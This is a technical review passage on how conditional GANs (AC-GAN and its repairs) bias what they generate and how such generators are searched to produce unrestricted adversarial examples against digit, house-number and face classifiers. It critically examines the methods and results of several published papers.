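$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[H(p(y \mid x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of each label given the image. The constraint limits the average ambiguity of the generated images. A larger weight on the auxiliary loss corresponds to a tighter limit, which keeps more images away from the boundaries between classes.

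To test this, Shu and colleagues built a dataset from MNIST digits in which class A contained 0s and 1s, and class B contained 0s and 2s. Half of the data were 0s, but a 0 gives no information about its class. As the weight on the auxiliary loss increased, the AC-GAN drew fewer 0s, and above a weight of 2 it drew almost none.

This dataset is deliberately extreme, but the same bias appeared on ordinary MNIST. The AC-GAN drew 1s as plain strokes and avoided 1s with serifs, which look more like 2s. Its images had an Inception score of 9.94, compared with 9.80 for the real digits. The score, which has a maximum of 10 for ten classes, is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover the classes evenly. A generator can therefore score higher than the real data by leaving out the difficult cases.

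Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, found that the bias can persist even if the generated images, taken together, match the real ones perfectly. They split the auxiliary loss on generated images into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log c(y \mid G(z,y))] = H_Q(Y \mid X) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q_{Y \mid X} \,\|\, c\big).$$

$Q_{Y \mid X}$ is the distribution of requested labels for a given generated image. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this distribution is from the auxiliary classifier's probabilities, and minimising it alone would make the two agree. The first term is the uncertainty about the requested label that remains once the image is known. Because the generator also minimises this uncertainty, it does best by drawing each shape only for the class to which $c$ assigns the highest probability. It would then draw the 60/40 shape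 only as a 4, never as a 9. The generated classes would therefore stop at the auxiliary classifier's boundary, even though real classes overlap.

Gong and colleagues confirmed the prediction on three overlapping bell curves, which the AC-GAN separated completely. Unlike the constraint view, their account also explains why variety can be low when the auxiliary loss has a small weight.

Odena and colleagues had judged the variety of generated images more favourably. They measured the similarity between pairs of images from the same ImageNet class, and the average score was 0.05 for real photographs and 0.18 for generated ones. In 84.7% of the 1,000 classes, the generated images were more varied than the least varied class of real photographs, which is an easy standard to meet. Classes with little variety also tended to be the hardest to recognise, so Odena and colleagues saw no trade-off between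 variety and quality. However, they compared different classes and did not test whether the auxiliary loss reduces variety within each class.

Distortion near class boundaries also occurs in other GANs, but the auxiliary loss in an AC-GAN adds a specific incentive for it. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017) examined "boundary distortion" as a general form of lost diversity in GANs.

### Repairs and the number of classes

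Gong and colleagues' repair, the TAC-GAN, adds a second auxiliary classifier $c'$ that trains only on generated images. It tries to work out which label the generator received, while the generator tries to make this difficult:

$$\min_G \max_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\log c'(y \mid G(z,y))\big].$$

If each class has its own separate set of shapes, $c'$ succeeds easily, which penalizes the generator. This penalty offsets the unwanted reward for low uncertainty, while the original auxiliary classifier still keeps images matched to the right classes. In a repeat of the experiment with shared 0s, the TAC-GAN kept the proportion of 0s close to one half at every weight tested.

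Gong and colleagues also report the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained network extracts from real and generated images. Lower values are better. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AC-GAN's FID was 82.45 and the TAC-GAN's was 7.22. This gap somewhat overstates the TAC-GAN's advantage, because both networks used an auxiliary weight of 1 and the AC-GAN needs a much smaller weight to score well. Even at smaller weights, the AC-GAN's images varied little within each class.

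A different problem arises early in training. Odena and colleagues found that variety fell quickly as they increased the number of classes in one model from 10 to 100, so they covered ImageNet with 100 separate AC-GANs of ten classes each. They had no well-supported explanation. Kang, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Rebooting ACGAN*, traced the collapse to the gradient of the auxiliary loss. If $F(x_i)$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $w_k$ is the auxiliary classifier's weight vector for class $k$, the gradient over $N$ images is

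$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - c(k \mid x_i)\big).$$

The bracket is large when the auxiliary classifier is wrong, which happens often early in training and more often when there are many classes. Nothing limits the length of $F(x_i)$, so the product can become very large. Training then focuses on classification and does little to make the images realistic.

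The repaired network, ReACGAN, scales every feature vector to length 1. It also changes the auxiliary loss to compare each image with images of other classes in the same batch. Once an image is similar enough to its own class, making it more typical no longer lowers the loss, which reduces how strongly training favors drawing only easy images.

Kang and colleagues compared the methods using the same underlying network. The middle column of the table gives results for projection, which uses no auxiliary classifier.

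| Dataset | AC-GAN | Projection (BigGAN) | ReACGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8.45 | 8.08 | 7.88 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 96.04 | 32.03 | 27.10 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, batches of 256) | 26.35 | 16.36 | 13.98 |

The values are FIDs. With ten classes, the three methods barely differ. On Tiny-ImageNet, the AC-GAN did worse than the same network without labels, which scored 76.15. The AC-GAN did better on ImageNet, which has more classes, so the number of classes is not the only factor. Implementation also matters. Gong and colleagues' AC-GAN had an FID of 184.41 on ImageNet.

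Song and colleagues attacked classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers, which have ten classes each, and for the gender of celebrity faces, which has two. Collapse from too many classes was therefore unlikely to affect their attack, but the bias towards easy images could, since it occurs even on MNIST.

### Conditioning without an auxiliary classifier

Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, returned to giving the discriminator the label, but changed how the discriminator uses it. Their starting point is the best possible discriminator score for an image $x$ with label $y$. With $p$ for the real data and $q$ for the generator, this score separates into two parts:

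$$\log\frac{p(x, y)}{q(x, y)} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The second part concerns only the image, and the first concerns how well the label fits it. Under a simple model of the label probabilities, the score takes the form

$$D(x, y) = v_y^{\top}\phi(x) + \psi(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $v_y$ is a learned vector for class $y$, and $\psi$ turns the features into a single number. The first term is an inner product, or projection, which is high when the features point in the direction associated with the class.

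The auxiliary classifier in an AC-GAN always rewards the generator for making the label more predictable. With the ratio $p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, the generator gains no lasting benefit from making the label more predictable than it is in the real data. For example, suppose real writers intend a certain shape as a 4 in 60% of cases. If the generator also draws that shape as a 4 in 60% of cases, the logarithm of the ratio contributes zero to the score for both labels.

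On ImageNet, Miyato and Koyama's AC-GAN eventually drew only one image for most classes, so they measured it at its best point, before training collapsed. Its Inception score of 28.5 was almost as good as the projection network's 29.7, but its average FID within each class was much worse, at 260.0 compared with 103.1. A generator that repeats one recognisable image per class can still have a high Inception score.

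BigGAN, a large ImageNet generator, uses projection. Dunn and colleagues point out that it therefore lacks the auxiliary classifier that Song and colleagues' attack uses on larger datasets. An attacker could train one separately, but Dunn and colleagues instead fine-tuned BigGAN's weights against the attacked classifier.

### What the bias means for an attacker

The auxiliary loss discourages images that fall between classes, which makes an attacker's images easier for people to recognise. But $f$ probably makes many of its mistakes on those in-between images, so it should misclassify fewer random samples from an AC-GAN than equally realistic samples from an unbiased generator.

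Before Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned their generator, which also had an auxiliary classifier, it rarely fooled $f$. This is only weak evidence for the bias, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on any realistic samples.

The bias describes how often images appear when $z$ is random. It affects a latent search less, because the search can move to codes that random sampling seldom reaches. The search still cannot find images that the generator is unable to draw, which may include 1s with serifs. A narrow range of 1s may also partly explain why people recognised so few of Song and colleagues' intended 1s, because it is hard to alter a plain stroke enough to change the classifier's answer while keeping the digit recognisable. This is conjecture, since Song and colleagues did not compare generators with different ranges of 1s.

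A less biased generator would produce more borderline images, but not all of them would be useful. Gong and colleagues suspect that because the TAC-GAN reproduces the overlap between classes, it sometimes draws the wrong class there. An attacker who switches to such a generator may therefore find more real classifier errors, but will also collect more images of the wrong class, which human judges must remove.

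## Searching an AC-GAN's latent space for images that fool a classifier

A latent search starts from a random latent code and changes it until the attacked classifier misreads the generated image. Song and colleagues built the best-known attack of this kind on an AC-GAN. If the source class is 3 and the target class is 8, the generator receives the label 3 throughout and its weights stay fixed, so only the latent code $z$ can change the image. (The abstract in the conference proceedings calls the results "Generative Adversarial Examples", an earlier name for the same images.)

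### The three loss terms

The search minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is the sum of three terms. The first, $\mathcal{L}_0$, counts once, while $\mathcal{L}_1$ has a weight of $\lambda_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ a weight of $\lambda_2$. The middle term, $\mathcal{L}_1$, is the distance penalty described earlier: the average amount by which the numbers in $z$ have moved more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ from their starting values $z^0$. The other two terms are

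$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}})), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}})).$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is low when the attacked classifier $f$ gives the target class a high probability, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ is low when the auxiliary classifier $c$ still classifies the image as the source class.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong class $k$ will do. With $x$ for the generated image, the first term becomes

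$$\min_{k \neq \text{source}} \big[-\log f(k \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the source class is 3 and $f$ assigns probability 0.5 to class 3, 0.3 to class 8 and 0.2 to class 5. The loss is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$, and reducing it means raising the probability of class 8. If class 5 later becomes more probable than class 8, the search switches to class 5.

The following example uses a latent code of only two numbers. The search started at $z^0 = (0.50, -0.20)$ and has reached $z = (0.72, -0.25)$, with a tolerance of 0.1. The first number has moved by 0.22, which is 0.12 too far, and the second has moved by 0.05, which costs nothing. The distance term is therefore $(0.12 + 0)/2 = 0.06$. If $f$ gives the target class a probability of 0.6, $c$ gives the source class 0.9 and both weights are 100, the total is

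$$\mathcal{L} = -\log 0.6 + 100 \times 0.06 - 100 \log 0.9 = 0.51 + 6.00 + 10.54 = 17.05.$$

The auxiliary term supplies 62% of the total, the distance term 35%, and the term that rewards fooling the classifier 3%. At this point, fooling $f$ more thoroughly by raising the target probability from 0.6 to 1 would lower the total by only 0.51. Moving the first number back to 0.60 would lower it by 6, and raising $c$'s probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it by 9.5. The fooling term, $\mathcal{L}_0$, matters more at the start of a search; it is 13.8 if $f$ gives the target class a probability of one in a million.

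The distance penalty is an average over the whole code, so a code of two numbers exaggerates the penalty for a single stray number. In a code of 100 numbers, the same overshoot of 0.12 would add 0.12 to the loss instead of 6.

### The search and its restarts

The attack needs white-box access, because the gradient passes from the output of $f$ back through the image and the generator to $z$. It then proceeds as follows:

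1. Draw a random code $z^0$ from a normal distribution and set $z = z^0$.
2. Generate the image, compute the loss and move $z$ a small step in the direction that lowers it.
3. Repeat the second step a fixed number of times.
4. Check the answer that $f$ gives to the final image. If it is the target class, keep the image. Otherwise, draw a new $z^0$ and start again.

(The published pseudocode has its final assignment the wrong way round and would never stop if run as printed.)

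The loop ends only when the attack has fooled $f$, so every image it returns fools $f$. The success rates that Song and colleagues report measure label validity, the share of these images that people assign to the source class. Failed searches do not lower these rates, and Song and colleagues do not report how many restarts the attack needed. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) instead counted every image that their gradient-free search of a conditional GAN produced. Up to 35% of 1.5 million generated digits were attacks by their criterion, which did not include a human check of each image.

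Song and colleagues tuned the search separately for each classifier. The table gives their settings for the attacks without added noise.

| Attacked classifier | Distance weight $\lambda_1$ | Auxiliary weight $\lambda_2$ | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Step size | Steps per start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST, certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
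| MNIST, certified (Wong and Kolter) | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Faces (CelebA), target "male" | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 200 |
| Faces (CelebA), target "female" | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |

The step sizes may be too large for the search to stay within its strict tolerances. Once a number in $z$ moves outside its tolerance, the distance term pushes it back by the step size times $\lambda_1/m$, where $m$ is the length of the code. With $m = 100$, this push would be 0.5 in the attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network, five times the tolerance. In the attack on Raghunathan and colleagues' network it would be 10, which would move the number far outside the range that a normal distribution usually produces. These figures assume plain gradient steps, as in the pseudocode. Song and colleagues do not report how far the final codes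 were from their starting points, and the tolerance is a poor guide to that distance.

### Adding noise to the generated image

A generator can draw only some of the images that people would accept. To widen the choice, Song and colleagues add a layer of adjustable noise:

$$G(z, \tau, y) = G(z, y) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau).$$

The variable $\tau$ has one entry per pixel, and $\tanh$ keeps each entry's effect between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. The final image therefore lies in an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the generated one. The search adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together. It rescales the gradient for $\tau$ to length 1 before each step, which Song and colleagues found effective. Since $\tau$ starts at random values, the image is noisy before the search begins.

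They set $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$ to 0.03 for house numbers and faces and to 0.3 for MNIST, and argue that small noise should not change what an image shows. But 0.3 is not small on MNIST. At that radius, Tramèr and colleagues' automated method changed people's labels for 21% of digits, although it was designed to change them. Because people label the finished images, a digit that the noise turns into another digit counts as a failure.

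An ordinary norm-bounded attack is a special case of this design. If the "generator" looks up a test image by its number, an infinite distance weight keeps the search on that image. With $\lambda_2 = 0$, the search optimises only the noise, and the objective resembles those of FGSM and PGD.

### What keeps a 3 looking like a 3

Song and colleagues gave the auxiliary term a weight of zero in every MNIST attack and 100 in every attack on house numbers and faces. Wang and colleagues' summary of the method combines the untargeted loss with the auxiliary term, but Song and colleagues ran untargeted attacks only on MNIST, so they never used the two together.

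Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_0$ alone can produce an image that really shows the target class, which is not an adversarial example. When the source class is 3 and the target class is 8, the most obvious way to make a good classifier output 8 is to draw an 8. On MNIST, nothing in the loss measured whether the image still showed a 3. The distance penalty discouraged large changes to $z$, but only the generator's conditioning, its learned tendency to draw the digit specified by its label input, tied the image to its class.

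*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) found that an AC-GAN represents the requested class reasonably well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that the generator draws the right class fairly reliably from random codes. In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) proposed measuring this reliability with GAN-test, the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images when it labels generated ones. Both papers measure averages, but the attack searches for exceptions. A generator that draws the wrong digit for one code in a hundred would have an excellent GAN-test score, and those codes would be among the easiest for the search to exploit. GAN-test also relies on a classifier to label images correctly, which the attack gives reason to doubt.

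Song and colleagues do not report how often people recognised the requested digit before any search, so it is unclear how much the search damaged the images. They also report no attack on house numbers or faces without the auxiliary term. Their hypothesis that $c$ helps because its mistakes are largely unrelated to those of $f$ is therefore untested.

The generator also had more data than the classifiers. Song and colleagues trained the classifiers only on the training images, but they trained the generator on every available image, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker could collect large amounts of data. For house numbers, this gave the generator 630,420 images and the classifier 73,257. On MNIST, the generator's training data contained all 10,000 test digits, including the 160 or so that the adversarially trained network gets wrong. If the generator nearly copied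 some of those digits, it would give the attacker ready-made errors. Song and colleagues don't report a run with a generator trained only on the classifier's training images, which would have shown how much the extra data contributed.

### Attacks on certified classifiers

Two of the attacked MNIST networks came with certificates for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with one hidden layer. For each wrong class, they consider the margin by which its score exceeds the correct class's score. A change within the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can raise this margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest sum of the absolute entries of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. That largest sum is hard to compute, so they replace it with an upper bound obtained from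 an optimisation problem they can solve. If every wrong class's margin is still negative after adding $\varepsilon$ times this bound, no attack in the ball can succeed. Their network got 4.2% of unaltered test digits wrong, and they proved that no attack in the ball could raise this above 35%. For Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's network, from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, the proven limit is 5.8%.

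Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images without noise for each source digit and each network. The table gives the percentage of images in which people saw the source digit.

| Source digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' network | Wong and Kolter's network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
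| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| Overall | 86.6 | 88.8 |

Without the 1s, the overall figures would be 90.8% and 92.3%. The scores are lowest for 1 and 7 on both networks, although the networks differ in design and training. This suggests that how often the attack fails depends more on how the generator handles these digits than on any feature of the classifiers.

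Song and colleagues say that their result does not break Wong and Kolter's original defence. One of the conference reviewers of their paper called the comparison between its 88.8% and Wong and Kolter's guaranteed 5.8% "somewhat misleading", because the defences were designed for a different kind of attack.

Suppose a generated 3 is within 0.1, in every pixel, of a certified test image of a 3 that the network classifies correctly. The certificate guarantees that the network also classifies the generated image as a 3, so that image cannot be a successful attack. Every verified success must therefore differ from every such test image of its class by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel. The certificates are correct, but they do not cover the images on which the attack succeeded.

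The two percentages also have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of all test digits, while the 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the network, so an attack that needed a thousand restarts for each image could still reach 88.8%.

For untargeted attacks, the search may not have been necessary. Raghunathan and colleagues' network misclassifies about one real test digit in 24, and Wong and Kolter's about one in 56. If the networks misclassified generated digits at similar rates, an attacker could collect thousands of errors by drawing random codes and keeping the images that were misclassified, without computing a gradient. The true rates may be lower, because AC-GANs tend to generate images that are easy to classify. Song and colleagues do not report error rates for randomly generated digits, so their experiment shows that the AC-GAN can produce recognisable images that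 these networks misclassify, but not how much the gradient search contributed.

### Targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

The targeted attacks are better evidence that the search works, because random draws would seldom produce a particular mistake. The adversarially trained MNIST network misclassifies 1.6% of test digits. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, about one digit in 560 would be mistaken for a given target class, and some confusions must be much rarer.

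Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. Digits have 90 such pairs and the gender labels have two. They attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and two networks of their own, which they trained with attack radii that varied at random up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The last two columns show how many of the returned images people assigned to the source class.

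| Dataset | Accuracy on real images | Success of PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows how well each network resists attacks in a norm ball. Song and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others, since the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. The PGD attacks also had to succeed on a given image, while a latent search could discard a bad starting point. The column does show that the three networks were not equally strong. PGD fooled the SVHN network more often than not, so the 84.2% on SVHN is weak evidence of how latent search fares against a good defence. The MNIST result is the most informative, because that network resists PGD well.

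Noise had no consistent effect on label validity. It raised validity by 7.4 percentage points on house numbers, a difference too large to be chance with about 9,000 images. It lowered validity by 4.4 points on faces, but chance could easily explain this because the two pairs tested had only about 200 images in total. The figures also don't show whether noise made the classifier easier to fool, which was the purpose of adding it, because the restarts mask any difference.

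All three datasets are small and simple. Song and colleagues chose them partly because workers can label digits and faces with little ambiguity, and avoided CIFAR-10 for that reason. A reviewer objected that GANs struggle with larger and more complex images, which left open whether the attack would work on a task such as ImageNet classification.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Song and colleagues tested whether the images fool networks other than the one attacked. They took the images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, removed those that people rejected, and gave the rest to five other classifiers. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

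| Classifier | Real digits | Attack without noise | Attack with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues' network | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Wong and Kolter's network | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

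Without noise, the attack transferred poorly to other networks. The attacked network misclassified all of the images, but a network with the same architecture and ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly. Most of the errors are therefore specific to the attacked network's weights, rather than the result of badly drawn digits that any classifier would get wrong. The certified networks did worse than the others, but they were also less accurate on real digits.

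With noise, Wong and Kolter's network had the largest drop, 35.2 percentage points. This is not surprising, because the network's certificates cover changes of up to 0.1 and the noise could reach 0.3. The drop may not be evidence of transfer, since random noise of the same strength might cause a similar one, which Song and colleagues did not test. Raghunathan and colleagues' network did slightly better with noise than without it, so its errors must come mainly from the generated shapes.

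*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that if two classifiers rarely disagree on a smooth generator's images, then most of those images have a small change that alters both classifiers' answers at once. This doesn't imply stronger transfer, because the theorem only establishes that such a change exists, and a search that uses only one classifier won't necessarily find it.

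### Why a small change to the code can cause an error

Song and colleagues explain the attack by carrying over the argument behind FGSM, that many tiny changes add up in a linear model, from pixels to latent codes. They suppose that a two-class classifier's score is nearly linear in $z$:

$$s(G(z, y)) \approx w_g^{\top} z + b_g.$$

Moving each of the $m$ numbers in $z$ by $\varepsilon$ in its most harmful direction then shifts the score by an amount they write as $\varepsilon m$. They argue that this can be enough to change the classifier's answer because $m$ is large.

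The expression $\varepsilon m$ leaves out the size of the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the exact worst-case shift in a linear score is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A generator with twice as many latent inputs and weights half as large would be no easier to attack, so a large $m$ is not by itself evidence of vulnerability. Vulnerability depends on the size of the shift relative to the score's distance from the decision boundary.

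A rough calculation shows how much near-linearity can explain. Suppose a classifier errs on 1.6% of random codes, each made of 100 numbers. If its score is linear in the code, the score follows a normal distribution whose mean lies 2.14 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. Moving every number by 0.1, the search's tolerance, shifts the score by at most one standard deviation, since $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. The share of starting codes from which the search can reach an error therefore rises from 1.6% to at most 12.6%, so at least 87% of starts would fail. Near-linearity can explain an attack that restarts often or moves well beyond its tolerance, but not one that succeeds from most starting points while staying close to them.

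A different argument does not need linearity. In a space of normally distributed codes, let $p$ be the share of codes whose images the classifier gets wrong. Whatever shape this set of codes has, the share of all codes that lie within a straight-line distance $r$ of it is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 1.6\%$, this gives 12.6% of codes within a distance of 1, 44% within 2 and 80% within 3. Two random codes of 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart, so a distance of 3 is short. A classifier can have a low error rate and still have an error near most codes.

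Fawzi and colleagues used this inequality to bound how robust any classifier can be. They count every change in the classifier's answer, even when the picture now shows something else and the new answer is correct. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) apply the inequality to each class of a conditional generator separately and count only wrong answers, which fits the AC-GAN attack better.

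The inequality becomes an equality when the boundary in latent space is flat. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are most robust when their latent boundaries are linear. This reverses the role of linearity in Song and colleagues' explanation. Near-linearity makes it easier for gradient descent to find an error, but a curved boundary would put errors close to even more latent codes.

Being free to make large pixel changes seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on digits from their own AC-GAN, so that the training and test images came from the same source. They then searched the AC-GAN's output for misclassified images that were close in pixels to a given test image. This search found far fewer errors than PGD did at the same distances, though they warn that it is hard to optimise and may miss some. Song and colleagues' attack has no pixel limit, so it can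 find errors that a search close to a given image would not.

### Whether the classifier or the generator made the mistake

The inequality about nearby codes applies to any set of codes, including those for which the generator draws the wrong digit. If the generator fails on 1.6% of codes, at least 80% of codes also lie within a distance of 3 of a failure. The inequality therefore explains why a search soon finds an image on which the label and the classifier disagree, but we can't use it to tell which of them is right.

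Song and colleagues blame the classifier because of the bound on random linear functions described earlier, their Proposition 1. The bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as the number of outputs grows and the term $\varepsilon K m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any input and $K$ is the largest possible weight. They infer from this that a generator, which has few inputs and many outputs, is more stable than a classifier.

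The second term alone is a valid bound. Each output is a sum of $m$ products, each of which can change by at most $\varepsilon K$, so no output can change by more than $\varepsilon K m$. This holds with certainty for any weights, independent or not. Proposition 1 gives a weaker bound because it adds a positive term, the only one that depends on the number of outputs. With 100 inputs, 784 outputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $100\,\varepsilon K$, while the proposition's bound is about $112\,\varepsilon K$.

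Having many outputs would not make a random linear function stable. If each weight is $K$ or $-K$ at random and all $m$ inputs change by $\varepsilon$, each output changes by about $0.8\,\varepsilon K \sqrt{m}$ on average, however many outputs there are. A generator with 100 inputs would then be 2.8 times less sensitive than a classifier with 784. Even this modest advantage assumes that $\varepsilon$ and $K$ are the same for both networks, although $\varepsilon$ measures changes in a latent code for the generator and changes in pixels for the classifier.

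Trained generators also look nothing like matrices of independent weights. The relevant matrix is the Jacobian, which records how quickly each pixel changes with each latent number. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) measured how unevenly the Jacobians of MNIST generators stretch different latent directions. The logarithm of the ratio of the largest squared stretch to the smallest ranged from about 12 to about 20. If the logarithms are natural, a step in the most sensitive direction changes the image at least 400 times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive one. For a 784 × 100 matrix of independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, random matrix theory predicts a factor of about 2. Independent entries of very unequal sizes could also produce a large ratio, so the measurement does not strictly rule out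 independence, but it does rule out the simple equal-variance case that makes the proposition appealing.

In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) found the same unevenness in every GAN they tested, including BigGAN. A few directions caused most of the change in the image, and these directions were largely the same throughout the latent space. Random steps tend to hide this, because each one mixes sensitive and insensitive directions and produces a moderate change. An attacker's gradient search can instead follow the sensitive directions, along which the generator is least stable and the image is most likely to stop showing its intended class.

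Zhang and colleagues measured the stability of an AC-GAN on MNIST. For 1,000 random codes, they sampled 2,000 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 and recorded the largest change in the image per unit of latent distance. Near the top of the range, this ratio was between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4, so a latent step of 0.5 can move an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 4 or 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about the distance at which Mądry and colleagues thought that some altered digits could confuse a person. The true maximum is probably higher, since random neighbours seldom lie in the most sensitive directions. An MNIST generator without class labels had a ratio of 27, so fixing the class makes a generator much steadier. This supports Song and colleagues' reliance on conditioning better than Proposition 1 does.

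Comparing upper bounds on the sensitivity of the generator and the classifier cannot show which network changes more. Even their exact sensitivities would not show which one made a given mistake, because a generator can change many pixels by thickening a stroke and still produce a 3, or change only a few and produce an 8.

There is better evidence that classifiers misclassify such images when the true label is known. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) generated its images with a fully differentiable process. It changed the latent variables of correctly classified samples and found images that flipped the model's prediction without changing the true label. Stutz and colleagues also found errors by searching the latent space of generators they had trained to approximate the data.

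When Raghunathan and colleagues' network disagreed with the requested label on Song and colleagues' images, people agreed with the label for nearly all of the 8s but fewer than half of the 1s. An argument from dimensions would predict the same result for every digit, because the generator and the classifier each had the same number of inputs and outputs for all of them.

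## Attacks that edit a given image or work without gradients

Song and colleagues' search starts from a random latent code and follows the classifier's gradient. An attacker who wants the classifier to mislabel a particular photograph must first find a latent code for it, and an attacker who can only submit images to the classifier cannot access its gradient. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) addressed both problems.

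### The inverter and its search

Zhao and colleagues train a WGAN-GP on unlabelled images, which gives them a generator $G$. A GAN has no built-in way to get from an image back to a code, so they train a separate network for this, the inverter $I$. For images, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z - I(G(z))\|.$$

The first term converts a real image to a code and back, and penalises any difference from the original. The second generates an image from a random code and penalises any difference between that code and the one the inverter recovers. This encourages the inverter to produce codes like those used to train the generator.

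A natural adversarial example for an image $x$ is then $x^* = G(z^*)$, where

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

In words, it is the image whose latent code is closest to the original's, among images that the classifier labels differently from the original. The definition uses the classifier's labels for the two images, not their true labels.

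Zhao and colleagues give two search algorithms:

- Iterative stochastic search draws $N$ random codes from a thin shell around $I(x)$, at distances between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, and submits their images to the classifier. If no label changes, it moves outward to the next shell. Otherwise it returns the closest success.
- Hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide range of distances. A success becomes the new upper limit, and a failure raises the lower limit halfway towards the upper one. Once the range is narrow, the algorithm checks thin shells just inside the upper limit until several in a row fail.

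With the paper's settings of $N = 5{,}000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$, the first algorithm would need 620,000 queries to reach a distance of 1.24. The second is about four times as fast. Neither uses gradients, so both work on a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees and has no gradient.

### Results on digits, and the same-class assumption

On 100 MNIST test digits, the average latent distance was 1.24 for a five-tree random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, an early convolutional network with 98.71% accuracy. LeNet needed the larger change for 78% of the digits. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 other classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues propose using it to compare classifiers without labelled data.

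Zhao and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with 20 digits, collecting 13 responses to each question. Participants judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against LeNet. They judged the random forest image to be closer to the original 87% of the time. The researchers do not report asking anyone which digit an image showed, so the study does not measure label validity.

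Instead, they assume that a small latent change leaves the class unchanged. They acknowledge that large changes can produce images that seem to belong to another class, and that this happened in some cases. Their generator takes no class label, so it can produce a different digit when the latent code changes. The risk is greatest for accurate classifiers, which need the largest changes. With a perfect classifier, the search would widen until the generator produced a different digit, and the method would count that image as a "natural adversarial example" even though the classifier had labeled it correctly. So although a large distance is a sign of a good classifier, an image found that far away is weak evidence of an error.

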